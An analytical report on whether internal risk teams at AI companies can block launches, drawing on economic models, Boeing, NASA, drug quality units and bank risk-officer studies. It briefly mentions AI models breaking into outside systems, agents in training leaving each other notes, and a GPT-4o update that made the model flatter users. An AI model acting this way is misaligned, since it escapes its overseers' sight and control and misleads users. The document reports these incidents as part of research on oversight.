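In the basic model, doing nothing is worth zero to both sides. But a risk team may benefit from doing nothing, since nobody can blame it for a product that never launched. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar possibility in a footnote, where the subordinate has an option that requires no research and is good for the subordinate but bad for the superior.

Suppose refusing a launch is worth 0.8 to the team. Research then adds only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a team with the right to decide puts in an effort of 0.2, half of what it put in when it had no rights. It would refuse most launches, usually without knowing whether they were dangerous.

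Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out the bad option in advance if both sides can recognise it, or otherwise letting the superior veto it once its effects are known. For a risk team, the equivalent might be a rule that it can refuse a launch only on stated grounds, with evidence.

### Rights on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's case of full delegation, the superior can't take the right back. They suggest that a contract, a company's charter, custom or the law might protect it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a firm can protect a decision right like this. A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can only lend the right, by promising not to interfere. Nobody outside the firm will enforce that promise, so the boss has to find it worth keeping every time.

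This gives a simple condition. Let G be the one-off gain from overruling the team, V the yearly value to the company of a veto that everyone believes in, and r the rate at which the boss discounts the future. The promise holds as long as

G < V / r

Suppose a respected veto is worth $20 million a year, because the team investigates harder, engineers fix faults early and good staff stay. At a discount rate of 10%, those yearly benefits are worth 20 / 0.10 = $200 million today. The chief executive will respect a refusal that costs less than $200 million. But if the team blocks a launch worth $300 million, overriding it is worth $100 million more than respecting the veto.

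A delegated veto is therefore weakest at the largest launches, which for an AI company are often those of its most capable models. This weakness is hard to see in the team's record, because a chief executive could accept twenty refusals in a row over modest products and still overrule one over a major launch.

Impatience also weakens the veto. At a discount rate of 20%, the same veto is worth only $100 million, so the boss would overturn the refusal that cost $150 million. An executive who expects a competitor to overtake the company within a year may well discount the future this heavily. Baker and colleagues find that the temptation to overturn a refusal also depends on what the boss knows. A boss who can't tell what a refusal costs has less reason to overturn it, but the chief executive of an AI company can normally estimate the cost from a sales forecast.

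### Where the argument could fail

Overriding a veto gains the full value of the launch only if the veto would have killed the launch, and most objections only delay it. If waiting six weeks costs $30 million in lost sales, the veto in the example would easily stand, however large the launch. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument. It matters less in a close race, where a company could lose its lead by being six weeks late.

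The argument also leaves out the information in the objection. A good risk team objects because it has found something. If its finding means a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company $1.5 billion, the expected loss is $150 million. The gain from overriding then falls from $300 million to $150 million, and the veto holds again. But the chief executive's calculation hardly changes if the accident would mostly hurt other people who couldn't recover their losses from the company.

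A larger company may also have more to lose by breaking its promise. The danger therefore comes when a launch is large compared with the rest of the business, as every launch is for a start-up with one product.

The example also assumes that a single override destroys the veto for good, but the staff may accept that the chief executive will step in once in ten years, when the stakes are exceptional. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who deliberately build this reputation by overruling subordinates on important matters and leaving them alone on the rest. The everyday veto then survives an override, which costs the chief executive much less than $200 million. The risk team's veto over the biggest launch is therefore weaker than the simple calculation implies.

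OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model close to launch, is a possible counterexample. It contradicts the theory only if the safety staff insisted on holding the model back while the leadership wanted to release it, and nobody outside the company knows whether that happened.

### Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's own aircraft, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). On large aircraft, the FAA routinely delegates more than 90% of certification work to companies in this way, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022). At Boeing, about 1,000 "unit members" act on the FAA's behalf, but their pay and prospects depend on Boeing.

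Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes how, in both crashes, a faulty sensor set off an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The committee found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

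In a 2019 Boeing survey of its unit members, 40.1% of those who replied said they had met with interference, and 37.1% worried about retaliation if they reported it. The FAA later proposed penalties for undue pressure on unit members, both between September 2018 and May 2019 and during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. But according to Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA also said the unit had done its job properly and the aircraft were safe. So these unit members seem to have resisted the pressure, at least in the inspections the FAA examined.

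In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina. For comparison, a single airline's 2011 order, mostly for the 737 MAX, was worth $22 billion. A fine of that size hardly affects whether the condition G < V / r holds.

In December 2020, Congress changed the rules for unit members, the company employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Under the new provisions in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a supervisor at a maker of large airliners who interferes with a unit member's work breaks the law and personally faces a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with certification work. Unit members report interference to an office inside the company, which must investigate and send the results to the FAA. Boeing can still select its unit members, but only the FAA can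 approve them. The law also requires the FAA to provide advisers for unit members. Boeing's safety chief told Aviation Week that every member now had at least one named contact at the FAA.

The pressure seems to have fallen but not gone away. In a 2022 survey, 13.9% of respondents reported interference and 24.1% worried about retaliation. Part of the fall may come from a change in method, because Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 one with questions developed together with the FAA. Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of the Boeing employees in the FAA's own survey, carried out between those two, raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

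Congress also ordered an expert review, which the FAA published as the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel, which finished in February 2024, conducted more than 250 interviews. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit and put much of the certification work under specialist managers. The panel thought this was better, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their superiors treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for. Boeing had no figures to show the panel whether its reforms were working.

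The Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2024), also found that the FAA had issued guidance on reporting interference but had not enforced its requirements. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that only 47% of Boeing employees surveyed in May 2024 agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

The FAA has also shown that it can take back authority it has delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing (FAA, 2026).

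The alternating weeks allow an unusually direct comparison between a company's own checkers and outside ones. But they covered the last step of production, not the design decisions behind the 737 MAX crashes, and everyone at Boeing knew that the regulator was watching. The FAA delegated partly so that its inspectors could spend more time observing critical stages of assembly (FAA (2025)). Aghion and Tirole count such relief from overload among the benefits of delegation.

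Boeing's case suggests that it helps if someone outside the company grants the right to decide. A Boeing manager can't cancel a unit member's authority, and the company loses something valuable if the FAA takes back the work it delegated. But a manager can still weaken that authority as long as the company controls the member's pay and next assignment.

### NASA and the separation of powers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed the way NASA was organised as much as the foam.

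NASA told the Board that any employee had the right to stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, and they were silent in the meetings where they were supposed to act as a check.

Money was one reason. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office that year but did not give its head direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for funds. In 1990 government auditors pointed out that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they checked, and NASA had still not changed this when Columbia was lost.

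The shuttle programme also decided what counted as a danger. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue. During Columbia's last flight, engineers were assessing the damage, but programme leaders saw no need for pictures of the shuttle and didn't authorise them. A right to refuse a launch helps little against a hazard the organisation has already classified as routine.

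A task force had suggested in 2002 that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, alongside NASA and its contractor, which would have given it a veto. The Board agreed that such a body should be able to halt a launch, but did not think the third key was a perfect solution. It recommended an independent engineering authority with broader powers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one Board member told Flight International. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the technical standards, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

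The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes keep technical authority and its funding separate from programme management. A submarine programme manager can't relax a safety requirement without permission from the body that owns it. The director of the nuclear programme serves for at least eight years. The nuclear Navy had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

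The Board's other example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither record proves that separation was the cause, because the Navy also trains its people intensively in past accidents, and the Air Force and commercial companies may have launched different rockets. Both records do show that an organisation can give engineers this much power and still operate submarines or launch satellites.

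Even when engineers hold authority separate from the programme managers, the head of NASA is above both and can take it back. The Board dealt with this partly by asking NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report to Congress every year on carrying it out (Columbia Accident Investigation Board). A later administrator who wanted the power back would have had to explain this to Congress.

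NASA's early response included a new engineering and safety centre for independent testing and review, according to a 2004 NASA plan. Such a centre can find problems that programme managers have missed, but its role is advisory unless it also controls exceptions to the standards.

### Drug quality units

US law requires every drug manufacturer to give an internal quality control unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The rule, 21 CFR 211.22, appears in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* and gives the unit more than a veto. The unit must have access to adequate laboratories. It also approves or rejects the specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality, and it can review production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. The company must put the unit's responsibilities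 in writing and follow them.

The rule has no provision for overriding the unit. A chief executive who ships a batch that the unit has rejected breaks federal law, not only a promise to the staff as in the model by Baker and colleagues. Besides losing the staff's trust, the executive can face legal action even if the batch turns out to be harmless.

An inspection described by FDAnews shows how such a right can fail in practice. A company's written procedures did not mention the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches, and someone outside the unit had both released a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, and reviewed and approved its manufacturing and quality records. One case can't show how often companies do this. Because the unit's right was a legal one, the inspectors could identify the violation from documents, without having to prove that anything was wrong with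 the cream.

The rule has a gap similar to Boeing's. It doesn't specify who appoints the head of the quality unit, who sets their pay or what protects them from dismissal, so a company that can't overrule the unit can still put someone more agreeable in charge of it.

It probably also helps these units that each decision is small. A manufacturer makes many batches, and rejecting one batch of cream is a small loss. In the loan example's terms, G is nearly always small, so most companies would have reason to respect the unit's decision even without the law. The law matters most for the rare batch that a company badly needs to sell.

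### How releasing an AI model differs

A quality unit compares a batch with a written specification, and Boeing's unit members compare an aircraft with an approved design and the FAA's requirements. An AI company's risk team often has no such standard. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over the Critical threshold was about what the company's words meant. If a team refuses a release because of a vague threshold, it invites an argument about interpretation, which the chief executive is well placed to win. The vagueness also makes it harder to tell a justified refusal from the reflexive refusals that Aghion and Tirole's footnote warns about. The Board's proposal for NASA addressed this problem by putting the engineers who could refuse a launch in charge of the standards as well.

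Releasing a flagship model is a decision much more like releasing the 737 MAX than releasing a batch of cream. The model may bring in a large share of a company's revenue for months, and a competitor may be about to launch something similar. A veto on loan from management is weakest under these conditions, so drug manufacturers' good experience with small, frequent decisions doesn't carry over easily.

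A model can also do damage before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas an untested drug can sit in a warehouse without harming anyone. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly, which the Board wanted to take away from the shuttle programme, would apply sooner than a veto over launches. A risk team with that power could use it, for instance, when agents in training start leaving one another notes.

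Approval of an AI model also goes out of date sooner than approval of a drug batch. A batch is finished when it leaves the factory, but an AI company can change a model's behaviour every few weeks, or overnight by editing its instructions. If the risk team must approve every change, it becomes overloaded, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, and starts to approve product teams' proposals without reading them. If it must approve only major releases, an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could go out without the team's approval.

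On the other hand, an AI company can correct some mistakes much faster than Boeing can, as OpenAI did with that update. If a company can watch for harm and reverse a change that quickly, its risk team may not need a veto before launch, provided the team has the right to order the reversal. That right doesn't help once the company has published a model's weights or a user has carried out an attack with the model's help.

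## Does it matter whom the risk team reports to?

The reporting line probably matters, because the people above a risk team set its pay, read its findings first and can dissolve it. Boeing's certification staff had this problem even though their authority came from a federal agency. The best data come from banks, where those with strong risk functions had smaller losses in the 2008 financial crisis. But the evidence on the reporting line itself comes from thirteen banks, and a later study found no sign that banks became safer when the law required them to appoint risk officers.

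### What a superior controls

In a hypothetical company, a red team of eight people reports to the vice-president in charge of an AI assistant. In January the vice-president sets the team's staffing and computing, out of the same budget that pays for new features. In spring the vice-president chooses which models the team tests first, and in December rates the team's manager, which affects the manager's bonus. Even if none of these decisions concerns a particular finding and the vice-president has no bad intentions, a manager who has delayed two of the vice-president's launches can expect a harder negotiation over next year's budget.

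The superior also passes the team's findings to everyone further up, and can soften them. Suppose the testers write that the assistant leaks saved passwords in 4% of hostile tests and should not launch. Their manager changes this to "needs further attention". The vice-president then summarizes it for the chief executive as "known issues with a mitigation plan". The chief executive approves the launch without knowing that the testers advised against it. Jen Gennai's edits to the Bard review at Google were one such softening, if the New York Times described them correctly.

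Companies sometimes say that a team has a "solid line" to the superior who sets its pay and tasks, and a "dotted line" to someone it may only inform. A head of safety with a dotted line to the board can tell directors about the passwords, but may still depend on the vice-president for a bonus. *Corporate governance banks* (2017), from the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, gives a bank's board the power to appoint and remove the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, and requires it to make sure that the bank has adequate staff. A Swiss bank's chief executive would therefore need the board's agreement to dismiss a chief risk officer over an unwelcome report.

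### Five possible superiors

If the risk team reports to the product head, it reports to someone who can have a fault repaired the same day and who knows about new features before anyone else. This arrangement works well for faults that the product head also wants to fix, but badly when the fix would delay the launch, because the product head then judges both the objection and the people who made it.

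A research head can better understand a worrying test result and can give the risk team access to unreleased models. But research heads also want computing power for their own experiments, and they may have little say over what the product group does with a finished model.

A risk team that reports to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, answers to someone who isn't responsible for launching products. Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues also found that product teams listen to lawyers. But a legal department looks for legal risk, so it may pay little attention to a harm that breaks no law. Lawyers may also prefer to keep an alarming finding confidential, or out of writing, in case someone sues.

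When the risk team reports to the chief executive, its budget doesn't compete with one product's features, and the chief executive can settle its disputes with any other part of the company. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and has little time to read test reports. If the chief executive rejects a warning, the team has nobody left to appeal to unless it can reach the board.

A board committee can hear that appeal, and its members' jobs don't depend on the next launch. But directors meet only a few times a year and can't follow a product's design from week to week. They also depend on managers for most of what they know, so they may learn more from a private session with the head of the risk team than from more material in the chief executive's presentation.

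### Banks with strong risk functions

Banks have had chief risk officers, who oversee risk across the whole business, long enough for economists to compare results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The data on the companies' risk functions cover 1994 to 2009.

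Ellul and Yerramilli combined six measures into an index of each risk function's strength. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. The index doesn't include the reporting line. It measures the officer's importance and the board's activity, which a company could change without changing whom the officer reports to.

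The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the whole sample. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) had 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. That corresponds to an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

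The differences were larger in the crisis. Banks with an index one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about these figures, which come from comparing different banks at one time. The 89% figure is also large partly because average profits were presumably low in the crisis.

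### Did the risk officer make the bank careful?

The same general caution may lead a bank both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad loans. Or, after a recent scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Either would produce the pattern in the data even if risk officers had no effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested these possibilities in several ways. One was to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as a cautious culture. The link between the index and tail risk remained, and the 13% figure comes from this comparison.

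Ellul and Yerramilli also looked for a change in risk functions that did not originate in the bank itself. Many banks had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian financial crisis and a major change in American banking law. The researchers used the average change at other banks of similar size to predict how strong each bank's risk function would be later. Banks with stronger predicted risk functions had lower risk. Other banks' appointments shouldn't directly affect a bank's losses, so the risk function itself probably explains some of the difference. However, banks of similar size may also resemble one another in ways that affect their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions do restrain risk, but that changes in banks' appetite for risk also explain part of the pattern.

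In the same study, banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. The bad experience did not seem to change how these banks ran themselves, which is discouraging for anyone who expects AI companies to reform after an accident.

The study also does not show which part of a risk function a company should copy. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with higher relative pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone had a statistically significant link with tail risk.

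### Seven banks against six

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) directly tested whether the reporting line matters. It had basic data on 372 US banks but details of the reporting line for only 85, most of them fairly large. At the end of 2006, the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six, while the other 72 had neither arrangement. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy.

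Between July 2007 and December 2008, shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size, capital and the kinds of assets each bank held. They found that, compared with the other 72 banks, the seven with a reporting line to the board did about 24 percentage points better and the six with a reporting line to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. In other versions of the model, these gaps were as large as 33 and 37 points, respectively. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern, with differences of roughly 10 and 17 points in the fullest model.

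Seniority doesn't easily explain the result, because eleven of the thirteen risk officers sat on their bank's executive board. Across the 372 banks, having a risk officer on that board made no significant difference to returns. Aebi and colleagues' explanation is that a chief executive wants growth while a risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it, so a chief executive who receives the risk officer's concerns may not give them enough attention.

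The estimates put the two groups about 52 points apart, twice the average loss, and it is hard to believe that a reporting line alone could cause so large a gap. The groups contain only six and seven banks, so one or two unusual banks could have a large effect on the results, especially in a model with 16 explanatory variables and 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them. But banks that gave their risk officer access to the board may have been more careful in other ways, and the researchers found no valid instrument, like the one in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, to rule this out.

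Two of their other findings qualify the case for reporting to a board. Banks with a board risk committee did worse than similar banks without one, unless the committee met often. In one version of the model, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting in the year with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore needed seven meetings to make up the difference, but the average committee met about four times.

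Banks with more independent directors also tended to do worse, though the result was statistically significant in only some regressions. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks for the sake of shareholders. If the directors of an AI company want faster growth than its chief executive does, reporting to the board won't help the risk team much.

Both bank studies also measure success mainly by what happened to the bank and its shareholders. An AI company could follow their lessons and still release a model that harms other people, if that harm doesn't cost the company money.

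### When the law required a risk officer

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the crisis, creating something closer to an experiment. Bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets needed a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The deadline for the committees was 1 July 2015, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023).

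*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) uses these rules to compare changes in risk at banks that had to adopt the new roles with changes at banks that did not. It also compares banks just above a size threshold in the rules with banks just below it. A bank with $11 billion of assets probably isn't much more cautious by nature than one with $9 billion, so the second comparison largely avoids the problem of careful banks choosing strong risk officers. The study found no evidence that either the committee or the officer changed a bank's risk.

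This seriously challenges the optimistic reading of the earlier work, but the study addresses a narrower question. The law required banks to appoint a risk officer but couldn't make the chief executive listen to that person, and the study measures neither the officer's pay nor whom the officer reported to. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the traders. Every bank in their sample also had a risk officer or an equivalent by 2008, before the law, so it may have changed very little among the largest banks.

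Together, the three studies suggest that standing and attention matter more than whether the post exists. Outsiders therefore learn less when an AI company announces a new chief safety officer than when it discloses the officer's pay, budget and access to the board.

### Effective challenge

In its 2011 guidance to banks on models, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve called for reviewers to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

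A reviewer needs the right incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's model underestimates how many borrowers will default when house prices fall. A reviewer whose bonus comes out of the lending department's profits has a reason to understate the problem. A reviewer who doesn't understand the statistics will miss it. A reviewer with the right incentives and skills can write an excellent report, but without influence, the lending department can ignore it. The reporting line mostly affects incentives and influence. It doesn't improve competence, and may reduce it if the reviewers end up too far from the people who build the models.

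In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge in similar terms. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

But the regulators now add that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. They still say a bank should manage conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of those who develop models and those who validate them. A bank may therefore choose its own structure as long as its reviewers can get a bad model changed. This fits the evidence from Dodd-Frank, which required a structure that had no visible effect. This freedom also makes a weak reviewer harder to spot, because outsiders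 can check an organisation chart more easily than a reviewer's influence.

The revised guidance is not binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so banks get no direct advice from it on reviewing a chatbot.

### Teams that AI companies dissolved

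AI companies have sometimes removed a risk team altogether. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with around seven. According to Platformer, an executive told the team at the time of the reorganisation that senior leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

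Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it was still investing in the field, but it removed the people whose job was to explain to a product team what a rule meant for its particular design. A policy office can survive a change of priorities more easily than a group that works on individual products, perhaps because it slows fewer products down.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had much more senior leadership. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and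 that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it.

Moving safety researchers into other groups can be sensible, since they may learn of new plans earlier there. But they then compete for computing power with their new superiors' projects, and nobody is responsible for asking what happened to the promised 20%. The case also shows that a senior position is not enough to secure resources, since even a chief scientist could not get computing power that the company had publicly promised.

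OpenAI's changes in 2026 moved responsibility towards Saachi Jain, who now holds Johannes Heidecke's former post as head of safety systems. OpenAI says the research leaders for all three kinds of catastrophic risk report to Jain. If so, their warnings have to go through Jain unless the leaders can go directly to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee.

### Meta gives product teams more of the reviews

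A company can also send a risk team less work without changing whom it reports to. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. Until then, staff reviewers generally had to approve a new feature or update before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The product team would then confirm that it had met them.

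Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex problems. That is a reasonable aim, because reviewers who must approve thousands of small changes will read few of them properly. But documents described by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Reporting directly to the board doesn't help reviewers with features they never see, and what they see depends largely on who classifies a change as low-risk. If the classification is based on the product team's own answers, a product manager who overlooks a danger will also overlook the reason to ask for a human reviewer. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had struggled to get product teams to consult them early, and under Meta's plan many teams would no longer have to consult anyone.

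### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In the Associated Press report, which covered both sides, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

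The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for several developers, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

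Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that holds dangerous models has good reason to control what its staff share, and safety researchers can break those rules too. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished a safety researcher over the details of outside contact that the job required. Colleagues who don't know which version is true may tell outside evaluators less, which would weaken one of the few ways a finding can leave the company without going through its executives.

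The case also shows that an independent reporting line has to reach the researchers who usually find the problem first. A rule like the Swiss one protects the chief risk officer from the chief executive, but it doesn't protect the researchers two levels below. They would need someone outside their management to review a dismissal before it took effect.

### Does independence cost a team its access?

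Product managers and some risk staff object that an independent team soon becomes uninformed. A red-teamer who works beside the engineers hears in March that the assistant will be able to send email, when changing the design takes an afternoon. A reviewer from a separate department may learn about it in September from the launch documents. Engineers may also talk less freely to someone who can report them to the board.

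Some evidence suggests that it does. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about writing scripts to scrape a product's output. Although an employee, the scientist had little better access than an outsider. Schuett accepts that internal auditors would add friction at frontier AI developers, and warns that senior management can still capture them. Campos and colleagues want an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure. A reviewer who has lunch with the engineers every day will find it harder to tell them to delay a launch.

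The objection is stronger against physical and social distance than against a separate reporting line. A safety engineer can sit with the team that builds the assistant, attend its design meetings and read its code, while the head of safety decides the engineer's bonus and next assignment. The engineer might still hold back to avoid conflict, but would not lose money by speaking up. A company can't get the same benefit by adding a secondary reporting line to the board if the product head still decides the engineer's pay.

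The cost to the business is less clear. Aebi and colleagues think that banks which raise the risk officer to the chief executive's level may earn less in normal times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions had higher returns on assets from 1995 to 2010, and that the difference was bigger in the crisis. These banks' shares did no better in ordinary years, though. Avoiding bad loans eventually raises a bank's profit, but an AI company that delays a model to protect people who aren't its customers may never earn the money back.

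## What do laws and government agreements require of internal risk teams?

No major law or agreement on frontier AI clearly gives an internal risk team the right to stop a release. Most require companies to manage risk systematically, and several add outside auditors or a board committee. The European Union's code of practice goes furthest in making risk oversight independent, because it prefers that the executive who monitors risk have no role in research or product development. California does the most for individual staff by protecting those who report a serious danger.

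### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft did not sign. The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company.

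1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
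4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Companies must have an internal risk team, but only the outside auditor and the board committee have to be independent. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* requires companies to "empower" the internal team but doesn't specify its powers or whom it reports to.

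None of the four layers includes a right to delay, restrict or cancel a release. The closest provision is the duty to make sure that problems are "remediated". A head of safety could argue that this means fixing a fault before launch, and a chief executive could answer that the company will fix it the following month. The accord does not specify who would settle the dispute. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, already has more power than the accord calls for any board committee to have. However, the accord does cover training, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release decision.

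In December the six signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to convene its independent board committee to review compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

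The auditor therefore arrives a month before the company must have the standards an auditor would normally check. The December list also gives the internal team a smaller job than the accord does, because the team only has to monitor safety, not make sure that faults get fixed. A company with a safety team could probably meet that deadline without changing anything.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said he was relying on the companies because their models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. The text leaves room for Congress to turn the measures into law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026),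 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. Under the accord, the staff who gave the warnings would have a board committee to report to. That could have helped, but OpenAI already had such a committee, and directors can act on a warning only if somebody tells them about it.

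### The European code of practice

The European Union has more detailed rules on who is responsible for what. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies that supply the most capable models have further duties because those models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

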